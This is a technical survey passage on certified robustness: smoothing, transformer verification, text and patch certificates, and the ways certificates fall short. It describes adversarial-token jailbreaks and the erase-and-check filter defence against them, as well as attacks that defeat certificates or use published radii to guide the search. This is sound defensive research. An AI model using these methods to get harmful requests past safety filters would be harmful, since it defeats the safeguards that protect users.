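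Lin and colleagues use a formula instead of a second network. They treat the part of the model before its last layer as approximately linear near the input, derive an approximate distribution for the class probabilities and sample from that. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. They say the formal guarantee still holds and offer a theoretical justification. However, their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution. A sound certificate also requires a limit on how far the approximation can be from the true vote share.

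Their formula also needs the model's derivatives, so it gives up some of smoothing's generality.

### Any architecture, but a different classifier

The theorem holds for any f, even a random one, so smoothing needs none of the bounding rules that limit CNN-Cert and α,β-CROWN. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a vision transformer with 305 million parameters as the classifier, preceded by a diffusion model with 552 million. α,β-CROWN had difficulty with vision transformers thousands of times smaller.

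Certification by randomized smoothing does not rule out any architecture, at least for classifiers whose inputs are numbers that one can add noise to. Text needs a different kind of noise.

Smoothing also works without access to the model's weights, because it uses only the predicted labels. Someone who can only submit inputs to a model can build and certify a smoothed version of it, if the owner allows 100,000 queries per input.

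However, the certificate applies only to the smoothed version. Suppose a model correctly labels an image and everything around it except one tiny region at a distance of 0.01. Noisy copies almost never land in that region, so the vote is unanimous and the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.91. The original model still fails on a change of 0.01, so reading the radius as a property of that model would overestimate its robustness almost two hundredfold.

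The smoothed version is less accurate than the original classifier. Carlini and colleagues started from a classifier that is 88.6 per cent accurate on ImageNet, but with denoising its accuracy falls to 82.8 per cent at σ = 0.25 and 60.0 per cent at σ = 1.

### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ changes

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R also covers ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√d, where d is the number of input values. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. The largest radius certifiable with 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5 is 1.91, which covers changes of only about 1.25 grey levels per value. The usual ℓ∞ test on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images allows changes of 8 levels.

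Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. For ℓ∞, three papers from 2020 found severe limits.

The source of the difficulty is visible in a simple classifier that adds up all d pixel values and predicts one class if the sum is above a threshold. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by dε. Independent noise partly cancels out, so its effect on the sum has a standard deviation of only √d · σ. To hide the attack, σ must be at least of the order of √d · ε, which is about 12 for ImageNet with an ε of 8/255. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies vote for the same class, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

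Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that changing the type of noise doesn't avoid this. Any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of size ε must have a standard deviation of at least the order of √d · ε on almost every pixel.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a broad class of smoothing methods that draw the noise for each pixel independently from the same distribution. They showed that for ℓp norms with p > 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a similar limit for methods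 that use only the labels the model predicts for the noisy copies.

These results limit what votes can prove when the base classifier could be anything, including the sum in the example. They don't prove that smoothed classifiers are fragile. A particular network may be much more robust than the votes can prove, and a method that uses more information about it might be able to show this. Li (2023) claims in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* that DSRS, a method that also samples from a second noise distribution, refutes the belief that black-box certification is "intrinsically loose". The limits don't apply to bound propagation, because it uses the network's weights.

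A picture can keep the same certified ℓ∞ radius when it is enlarged. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise. For example, repeating every pixel in a 4 by 4 block enlarges a picture from 56 to 224 pixels per side. A classifier that first averages each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so it can tolerate four times the original σ. The certified ℓ2 radius and √d both become four times as large, so their ratio, the ℓ∞ radius, stays the same.

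Averaging pixels helps only if the classifier doesn't need the detail that averaging removes. To reduce the noise from σ = 3.2 to a manageable 0.2, a classifier would have to average blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. An ImageNet photograph would then be only 14 pixels wide, too coarse to recognize most of the 1,000 classes.

The number of pixels matters less if the attacker can vary only a few quantities. Brightening a photograph changes every pixel, but a single number describes the change, so the defender can randomise that number instead of the pixels. For brightness changes of up to 40 per cent in either direction, Li reports 70.0 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet.

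### Patches: exact votes instead of random ones

In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels inside a small square as much as they like, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. A 5 by 5 pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 75 colour values, and changing them all from black to white is an ℓ2 change of about 8.7, far beyond the radii that Gaussian smoothing certifies.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, hide most of the image instead of adding noise. In one version, the classifier receives only a vertical band a few pixels wide and predicts a class, which counts as one vote. This is repeated with the band starting at each column of the image, wrapping around at the edge.

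A patch can affect only the bands it overlaps, and a patch m pixels wide overlaps at most m + s − 1 bands of width s. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a patch of width 5 can therefore affect at most 8 of the 32 votes if the bands are 4 pixels wide. Each affected vote can move from the top class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, so the prediction cannot change if the lead is more than 16. A vote of 26 to 6 gets a certificate because the attacker can bring it only to 18 to 14, but a vote of 22 to 10 does not because its lead is only 12.

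The classifier labels every band, so the vote count is exact and the certificate has no failure probability. Certification takes 32 runs of the classifier instead of 100,000. The classifier can have any architecture, but it has to recognise objects from narrow strips, so it usually needs to be trained on such strips.

This certificate covers a five-pixel-wide patch anywhere in the image, even one as tall as the image. It doesn't cover two separate patches of that width, because together they could affect 16 votes. The lead would then have to be more than 32, which is impossible with 32 votes.

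## Transformers and language models

Smoothing can certify a transformer of any size, but the certificate applies only to the smoothed version. To certify the transformer itself, a verifier has to propagate bounds through attention. CNN-Cert has no rule for this step, and verifiers that do have one still have difficulty with networks far smaller than those in everyday use. For text, one must also decide which changes to the input a certificate should cover.

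### What attention computes

A transformer represents each piece of its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. In a text the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in an image they are usually square patches. An attention layer updates each position in four steps:

1. It multiplies every embedding by fixed weights to get three new lists: a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the query of the current position by the key of every position, entry by entry, and adds up the products. After division by a constant, this gives one score per position.
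3. It applies softmax to turn the scores into proportions.
4. It adds up the values of all positions, weighted by these proportions.

Linear bounds are exact for the first step, as they are for any weighted sum. The products that make attention hard to bound are in the second and fourth steps.

### Bounding a product with planes

Suppose x is an entry of a query, y is an entry of a key, and both can be anything from −1 to 1. To bound a margin from below, the verifier may need a plane that stays under the product xy. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, derived such a plane for what they believe was the first transformer verifier. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, added its mirror image. On this range the two planes are

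−x − y − 1 and x + y − 1.

At x = y = 0 both planes equal −1, although the product is 0. No plane that bounds the product from below can be higher there. The product is −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so such a plane is at most −1 at both corners. The origin is halfway between them, so the plane's height there is the average of its heights at the corners, which is also at most −1.

The choice of plane still matters. If y always equals x, the product is x², which is never below 0. But the verifier computes its plane using only the ranges of x and y, and substitutes x for y afterwards. The first plane then becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1, and the second becomes 2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = −1. The average of the two planes is −1 everywhere, which is a much better lower bound than −3.

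Any weighted average of two valid planes is also valid. Liu and colleagues write the higher of the two planes as

first plane + ReLU(second plane − first plane).

The weight in the average is then the slope of this ReLU's lower line, so methods for choosing such slopes in ordinary networks also apply here. One version of the tool, r-BuFFeT, uses an area rule like CROWN's to pick one of the two planes. The other, o-BuFFeT, adjusts all the weights by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

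Averaging can't raise the bound above −1 in this example, but splitting the range of x can. If the verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately and recomputes the range of y each time, one of the two planes in each half becomes the constant 0, which is the exact minimum. α,β-CROWN splits products this way with its GenBaB method.

### Softmax and layer normalization

Softmax divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. If there are two scores and each can be anything from −1 to 1, each exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum lies between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing one interval by the other gives a proportion between 0.07 and 3.69, even though a proportion can't exceed 1. The true range is 0.12 to 0.88. The computed range is too wide because the same exponential appears in the numerator and the denominator, and interval arithmetic treats the two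 as independent. Writing the proportion as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores, removes the repetition and gives the exact range.

Shi and colleagues build their linear bounds for softmax from separate rules for the exponential, the reciprocal and the product. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) bounds the function as a whole. In tests on 500 MNIST images with three small attention networks, linear versions of these bounds certified significantly more images as robust than the existing linear bounds did. They also improved results on a transformer for sentiment analysis.

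The weighted sum in the fourth step can lose precision too. If two positions both have the value 5, the result is always 5 because the proportions add up to 1. But a verifier that uses only the bounds on each proportion, say 0.3 to 0.7, gets a range of 3 to 7.

The division in layer normalization makes it hard to bound, so Shi and colleagues removed that step from the networks they trained. They kept only the subtraction of the mean, which is linear, and they report that accuracy stayed comparable. Their certificates apply to these simplified transformers but not to standard ones.

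### Why the Lipschitz shortcut fails

A finite Lipschitz constant would give a certified radius without any of these rules. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded.

An example with three positions shows the reason. The positions hold the numbers δ, M and −M, and each number serves as its own query, key and value. At δ = 0, the first position has equal scores for all three positions, so its output is their average, 0. If δ rises slightly, the score for M rises and the score for −M falls, both in proportion to M, and the two values are 2M apart. The output therefore changes at a rate of (2M² + 1)/3 per unit of δ. This rate is 1 for M = 1, 67 for M = 10 and 6,667 for M = 100, so no single constant bounds it for every M.

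Kim and colleagues propose an alternative, L2 attention, that does have a finite Lipschitz constant. As with the other Lipschitz methods, the network has to be built with the method's own layers.

Limiting the size of the embeddings makes the Lipschitz constant of standard attention finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the constant then grows at most like √n, where n is the number of tokens. On real text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, the measured local constant grew more slowly, like the fourth root of n, so going from 16 tokens to 256 would double it. On inputs constructed to be as bad as possible, it grew like √n, and the same increase in tokens would quadruple it. A certificate has to allow for the √n rate unless those inputs can be ruled out.

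### Proofs for small text transformers

Shi and colleagues tested their verifier on classifiers that decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. They trained transformers with one to three layers on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The attacker could move one word's embedding within an ℓ2 ball. These are the average radii for ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words:

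| Data | Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified by Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each additional layer makes the interval certificates hundreds of times smaller. The linear bounds shrink much less, but on Yelp they still drop from about half the distance in the last column to 7 per cent of it. Some of that gap may be real fragility, because the last column comes from trying every word in the vocabulary, and a point between two words might change the label at a smaller distance.

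Attention also makes bound propagation slower, because each position depends on every other, so working backwards through all layers requires coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues instead work forwards through the attention layers and keep coefficients only for the words the attacker can change. On smaller versions of their networks, this cut the time from 140–181 seconds to 24–26 seconds with almost no loss of precision. They left out BERT because no method at the time could verify it tightly.

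Certificates can also help identify which words matter to a model's prediction, since a word probably matters if the model tolerates only a small change to it. On 100 SST sentences, the words with the smallest certified radii had stronger sentiment on average than the words chosen using gradients. The words with the largest radii were almost all neutral.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, which uses zonotopes instead of planes. DeepT extends zonotopes to ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls and adds rules for softmax and for products of two variables. Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art.

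Five years later, Liu and colleagues tested their averaged planes on ten models: transformers with one, two, three and six layers and TinyBERT, a four-layer language model, each trained on both datasets. The attacker could move one word within an ℓ1 ball. With one layer, their tools certified about the same radii as Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the certified radii were up to about 2.7 times as large.

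The optimisation is slow. Finding the largest certifiable radius for a six-layer SST model took 11 seconds on average with the older method, 13 with r-BuFFeT and 974 with o-BuFFeT. Since r-BuFFeT takes only slightly longer than the older method, it is a sensible first attempt. Liu and colleagues call the 2020 method the state of the art and compare their tools only with it, so they did not test whether BuFFeT beats DeepT.

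They also mention an exact method for transformers that use sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, but say it is less scalable.

### Vision transformers in the 2025 competition

The vision transformer benchmark in the verification competition gives a more current measure, because several tools ran on the same problems. Its two networks classify CIFAR-10 pictures, and the attacker can change every pixel value by up to 1/255, or one grey level. Kaulen and colleagues list the details:

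| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch width in pixels | 16 | 8 |
| Training | Adversarial (PGD) | Adversarial, with a small interval loss |
| Clean accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The designers, who belong to the α,β-CROWN team, deliberately kept the networks small, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which is easier to bound. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. Patches 16 pixels wide divide a CIFAR-10 image into only four pieces, and patches 8 pixels wide divide it into 16.

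The benchmark has 100 images for each network and a limit of 100 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 instances, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. No other tool has a result on this benchmark, and none of the three found a counterexample.

The designers removed images that a basic version of CROWN could easily verify and images on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 restarts, so these counts aren't certified accuracies. α,β-CROWN's 125 proofs therefore show what optimised bounds and GenBaB's splits add to the basic method. On the other 75 images, a strong attack found no adversarial example and the best verifier could not prove robustness.

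Attention isn't always this hard to verify. Two other benchmarks in the competition include vision transformers within networks that have only four or five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 81 of their instances. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges, as α,β-CROWN does for the collision-avoidance networks, but a CIFAR-10 image has far too many inputs for that.

### From embeddings to words

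A ball around an embedding poorly describes how an attacker can change a text. Attackers replace one word with another, but only some points in the ball are embeddings of words, and Liu and colleagues concede that it may contain few meaningful ones. A large certified radius might therefore not rule out any replacement that an attacker would try.

Word-substitution certificates start from a list of allowed replacements for each word. For each word, the verifier encloses the embeddings of the original and its replacements in a box, with one range per embedding entry, and propagates these bounds through the network. A 20-word sentence in which each word can take five forms, counting the original, has about 95 trillion variants, and the boxes cover all of them in one calculation. The boxes also contain many points that don't correspond to any word, so although the certificates are sound, the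 verifier may fail to certify a sentence because of a point that no attacker could reach.

According to Shi and colleagues, two groups used interval bounds in 2019 to train convolutional and recurrent text classifiers with certified robustness to synonym substitutions. DeepT was the first tool to certify transformers on long word sequences when any of the words can be replaced by their synonyms. Bonaert and colleagues estimate that checking every combination one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as using DeepT.

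The safeNLP benchmark, described by Kaulen and colleagues, starts with sentences from two collections, one of questions asking whether the speaker is a robot and one of medical queries. Its designers create variants of each sentence by altering characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, converts the variants into embeddings. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives the same label to every point in the smallest box containing these embeddings.

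α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, with proofs for 433 boxes and counterexamples for 647. But the network it verified has just two layers and about 4,000 parameters. The proof takes Sentence-BERT's embeddings as given, and it says nothing about a rephrasing that Vicuna didn't produce unless its embedding happens to fall in the box. A counterexample is also only a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence.

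### Voting over altered texts

Smoothing for text replaces Gaussian noise with random edits and takes a vote in the same way.

One kind of edit replaces each word with a random member of its synonym list. If an attacker exchanges a word for another with the same list, the altered copies have the same distribution as before, so no votes change. If the two lists have the same length and share 80 per cent of their words, one exchange can change at most 20 per cent of the votes, two can change 36 per cent and three can change 49 per cent. A label with 95 per cent of the votes would keep its majority after two exchanges but might lose it after three.

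In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) apply smoothing to large language models under synonym attacks. They argue that earlier methods give loose bounds because random edits change the text's meaning, and that repeated sampling takes too much computation. Their method groups the altered texts by meaning and filters out the noisy ones before the vote. They report larger certificates and less computation than earlier methods.

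Swapping words can't protect against insertions or deletions, because these change the length of the text. RS-Del, which Huang, Marchant and colleagues proposed in 2023, handles them by deleting each token independently with some probability p and taking a vote over the classifier's predictions on the shortened copies. Its certificate covers every combination of up to r insertions, deletions and replacements.

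Replacements are the hardest of the three to withstand. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the chance that a random deletion removes all of them is pʳ. When that happens, the shortened copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. If the top label originally had a share p_A of the votes, it must therefore keep a share of at least

pʳ − (1 − p_A).

If each word is deleted with probability p = 0.9 and the classifier picks the original label for a share p_A = 0.98 of the shortened texts, the lower bound on that share is 0.51 after six replacements and 0.46 after seven. The certificate requires more than 0.5, so it covers six. But deleting 90 per cent of a 20-word sentence leaves only two words on average, which is rarely enough to judge its meaning. Covering even one replacement requires a deletion probability above one half. The method is better suited to long, repetitive inputs,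 and Huang and colleagues tested it on malware detectors that read program files byte by byte.

RS-Del works with any classifier architecture, but each certificate requires many runs of the model, as with other smoothing methods. The model usually also needs to be trained on shortened inputs.

### Erase-and-check

Attackers can add tokens to a harmful request so that a chatbot answers it instead of refusing. In 2023, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a certified defence called erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with some tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

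If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions the defence checks has exactly those tokens erased, so it is the original request. If the filter flags the original, the defence rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the tokens were. So if the filter catches 95 of 100 harmful requests, the defence still catches at least those 95 under attack. This proof involves no sampling error and doesn't depend on the filter's layers. Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2, a large language model, and DistilBERT, a much smaller trained classifier, as filters.

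The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 may be the attacker's, the number of versions to check is:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than 5 × 10²⁰ |

The first is practical even with a large filter, and the last is possible only when very few tokens are added. Even with three added tokens instead of 20, the defence would have to check 166,751 versions.

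Harmless prompts have no such guarantee, and erasing tokens makes false alarms more likely. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of the versions it checks, a defence that checks 21 versions of each prompt could reject up to 21 per cent of harmless prompts. The certificate also covers only added tokens, so the filter may miss a request that has been reworded.

### Certificates for language models in 2026

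A classifier's prediction stays the same if it returns the same label. A chatbot can phrase the same good answer in many ways, so requiring identical text would be too strict, and whoever designs the certificate has to define which property of the answer it protects. Erase-and-check avoids this problem by certifying a filter instead of the chatbot.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) claims the first certified guarantees for language generation, including tool calls and instruction following, against an attacker who tampers with the training data. These guarantees do not protect against maliciously altered prompts.

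*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to the prompt that preserve its meaning. These changes shift the average output of parts of the model in a consistent direction. Correcting the shift requires no retraining and increases the share of examples that can be certified. The certificates are useful for ordinary variation in phrasing, but a guarantee about random changes allows rare phrasings to fail, and an attacker, who doesn't choose at random, may find one. The paper leaves long answers to future work.

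An attacker can also spread a request over several messages in a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses certificates for this setting.

### Three separate obstacles

The only obstacle specific to transformers is a lack of rules for bounding some of their operations, and researchers have largely removed it. Rules now exist for products and softmax, and α,β-CROWN's library supports transformers. Shi and colleagues' bounding planes would also fit CNN-Cert's derivation, which already uses planes in several variables for max pooling, so a developer could add them to a new version of CNN-Cert. Keeping the bounds tight enough to be useful after many layers is harder.

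Size limits verifiers on any architecture. In a language model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a 1,000-token prompt has about 4.1 million input values, and each layer outputs as many. Storing a 32-bit coefficient for every pair of input and output would take about 67 terabytes for a single layer. If the attacker can change only 20 tokens, the forward method of Shi and colleagues reduces this to about 1.3 terabytes, still far more than a GPU can hold. Large language models also have dozens of layers, and on Yelp two extra layers shrank the certified radius almost sevenfold. Convolutional networks run into the same two problems, as CNN-Cert's nearly empty certificates for Tiny ImageNet showed.

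The third obstacle is that there is no agreed set of harmless changes to text. For images, changing each pixel by one grey level is harmless almost by definition. Replacing "inexpensive" with "cheap" in a restaurant review doesn't change the facts, but it may turn praise into a complaint. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Sets defined by synonym lists, edit distances or boxes around generated variants all include some changes that alter the meaning and leave out many that don't. Users of smoothing still have to choose one of these sets, as does anyone certifying a convolutional text classifier.

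## What a correct certificate leaves out

For images, at least, researchers can precisely define a set of small changes, and a sound verifier can prove that none of them alters the prediction. Cullen and colleagues don't dispute these proofs, but they argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They say a certificate covers less than words like "certified" and "guaranteed" lead people to expect, and attackers can use what it leaves out.

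### Certificates for wrong answers

A certified radius guarantees that the predicted class will not change within that radius, whether or not the prediction is correct. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also defines certification this way. If a model labels a cat as a dog with a certified radius of 0.5, the label is guaranteed to remain "dog" under every change to the input smaller than 0.5.

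The extreme case is Cullen and colleagues' constant classifier, which gives the same class 75 per cent of the votes for every image. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34, for every image, even pure noise. The true radius is infinite because the prediction never changes. For a network with constant scores, CNN-Cert's bounds would hold at any radius.

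A network that gives every image the same label is right 10 per cent of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes, so its certified accuracy is only 10 per cent. Yet it would rank above every useful network by average certified radius, the measure that CNN-Cert's experiments report. Certified accuracy is the better measure, but it requires correct labels. Once a model is in use, incoming images have no labels, so the user gets a radius without knowing whether the prediction is right.

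### Inputs altered before certification

Suppose a photograph of a cat is 0.3 from the boundary where the model's prediction becomes "dog". An attacker changes it by 1.0, straight across the boundary, so the altered photograph is 0.7 beyond it. If no other boundary is closer, a verifier could certify "dog" for any radius below 0.7, more than twice the largest radius it could certify for the original. Both certificates would be correct, because the attack was larger than the original's certified radius.

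A better verifier couldn't detect the attack either. It receives only the model and the picture, so it computes the same radius whether the picture came from a camera or an attacker.

A certificate can still protect a system if the attacker's changes have a known limit. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, consider a system that certifies each input it receives at radius ε and abstains if it can't. If the attacker changed the input by at most ε, the original lies inside the certified ball around the altered input, so the model gives both the same prediction. The attacker can make the system abstain but can't make it give a different answer.

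With ε = 0.5, an attacker who changes the cat photograph by 0.5 gets only 0.2 past the boundary, and the system abstains. To obtain a certified "dog", the attacker needs a change of at least 0.8, which is the distance of 0.3 to the boundary plus ε. In general, the change must be at least the original's minimum distortion plus ε, because the ball around the altered image can't overlap the region around the original where the model gives the original label.

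The system will also abstain on some unaltered images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) measures this for a detector that rejects inputs in a band around the class boundaries. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the detector rejected 4.0 per cent of unaltered images at a declared radius of 0.05, 20.0 per cent at 0.3 and 32.2 per cent at 0.5. Without adversarial training, it rejected 93.6 per cent at 0.5.

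These false alarms are evidence against Cullen and colleagues' claim that the only reliable and actionable information from a certification method is the absence of a certificate. Many unattacked images have no certificate, while a certificate at least guarantees that a known set of changes won't alter the model's prediction.

### Converting a radius to another norm

An attacker may also measure the size of a change differently from the defender. If a model has a certified ℓp radius of r on inputs with d values, Cullen and colleagues' theorem implies that the guaranteed ℓq radius is

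r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)),

where 1/∞ counts as 0. For an ℓ2 certificate and an ℓ∞ attacker, this is the familiar r/√d. The results for some typical radii are:

| Certificate | Input values | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius 0.5, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ℓ2 radius 0.5, ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33/255 |
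| ℓ∞ radius 8/255, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

On ImageNet, the ℓ2 certificate covers a change of one grey level to any 16,256 of an image's values, about 11 per cent of them, but not to all of them.

The ℓ∞ certificate in the last row has the opposite weakness, so neither kind of certificate is stronger in general. It covers moving all 3,072 values by eight levels at once, an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, but not moving a single value by nine levels.

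Cullen and colleagues' theorem shows that switching norms makes a certificate's guarantee smaller but doesn't remove it, so their claim that an attacker can negate any certificate this way is too strong. The theorem shows only that the certificate no longer rules out adversarial examples outside the guaranteed radius, not that they exist there. A defender who expects ℓ∞ attacks would do better to certify in that norm directly, although this is hard to do with smoothing for images with many pixels.

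### Natural-looking changes outside the ball

A soft shadow across a photograph changes many pixels considerably, so it is large in any norm, but it can look natural. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for smooth changes of this kind that keep the colour balance. They wanted the classifier to give the altered image both a wrong label and a large certificate.

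They succeeded on nearly every image that the smoothed classifier didn't abstain on. The average certified ℓ2 radii were:

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Altered images, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
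| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues say that the altered images get larger radii on average across models and noise levels, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. They tried ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

Altered images tend to lie near class boundaries, so a small certificate may indicate that an image has been altered. Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing, and the CIFAR-10 results show that it can fail badly.

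Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which have ℓ∞ certificates. For the eight larger networks at a radius of 2/255, an average of 50.2 per cent of the altered images were certified with a wrong label, while 46.1 per cent of natural images were certified with the right one. At 8/255 the figures were 32.7 and 28.8 per cent. These figures come from the paper's table, and they don't match its text, which gives a success rate of about 15 per cent at 2/255.

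Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that all of these certificates are technically correct. The attack changes the image by more than the certified radius, so the original image's certificate doesn't cover the altered version. The proof still holds, but the attack defeats any system that treats a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

### Certificates for rotation, blur and brightness

Certificates can also cover changes such as rotation and brightening. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) does this by randomising the rotation angle or the amount of brightening instead of the pixels.

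To certify an image against brightness changes, the classifier labels copies of it with random shifts in brightness, and each label counts as a vote. Brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it once by 0.3, so an attack only moves the centre of the random shifts, and the smoothing formula applies to the size of that move. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the top class has at least 95 per cent of the votes, the certificate covers brightness changes of up to 0.3 · 1.645, or about 0.49, however many pixels the image has.

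Rotation is harder. Turned pixels don't line up with the original grid, so the program has to interpolate their values, and rotating by 10 and then 20 degrees gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 30. The method therefore certifies a finite set of angles and covers the gaps between them:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles.
2. Compute an upper bound on how far, in ℓ2 distance, a rotation by any angle in between can be from the nearest of these pictures.
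3. Use ordinary smoothing to certify each picture at a radius larger than that bound.

If every picture passes with the same label, no rotation in the range can change the prediction. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles, and computing the bounds took less than two seconds per image.

They tested 500 images from each dataset. This table shows the ImageNet results, in per cent, together with the accuracy of an ordinary network under the same attacks:

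| Change | Range | Certified | Certified model under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

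For blur and brightness, the certified accuracy is within about a point of the accuracy under attack, so a tighter certificate could add little. The certified models also do far better than the ordinary network. For rotation, the certified and ordinary models perform about the same under attack, and for scaling the ordinary network does better. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to harm even an undefended model much, while certification lowers accuracy on unaltered images. However, the ordinary network's accuracy under attack is not guaranteed, and a better attack might lower it.

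The guarantees depend on details of the set-up. The brightness certificates allow pixel values beyond the valid range, but bright areas in a stored photograph would saturate at white. For rotation, the model blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so the corners don't affect its prediction.

TSS also only partly addresses the attack by Ghiasi and colleagues. It certifies robustness to a uniform change in brightness across the image, but a shadow darkens some parts more than others. It can certify robustness to some combinations, such as rotation with a change in brightness and a small ℓ2 perturbation, but someone has to derive a certificate for each type of change.

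There is also no simple way to certify robustness to every change that people would consider harmless. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can define this set of changes formally. One could train a second network to judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues regard ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement and a basis for other certificates. TSS's rotation certificate supports this view because it relies on an ℓ2 certificate at each angle.

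### Whether to publish certificates

An attacker can use the certified radius to skip changes too small to alter the network's prediction. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used this to guide an attack that found the smallest adversarial change 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10 per cent. The changes still lie outside the certified radius, so the certificates remain correct.

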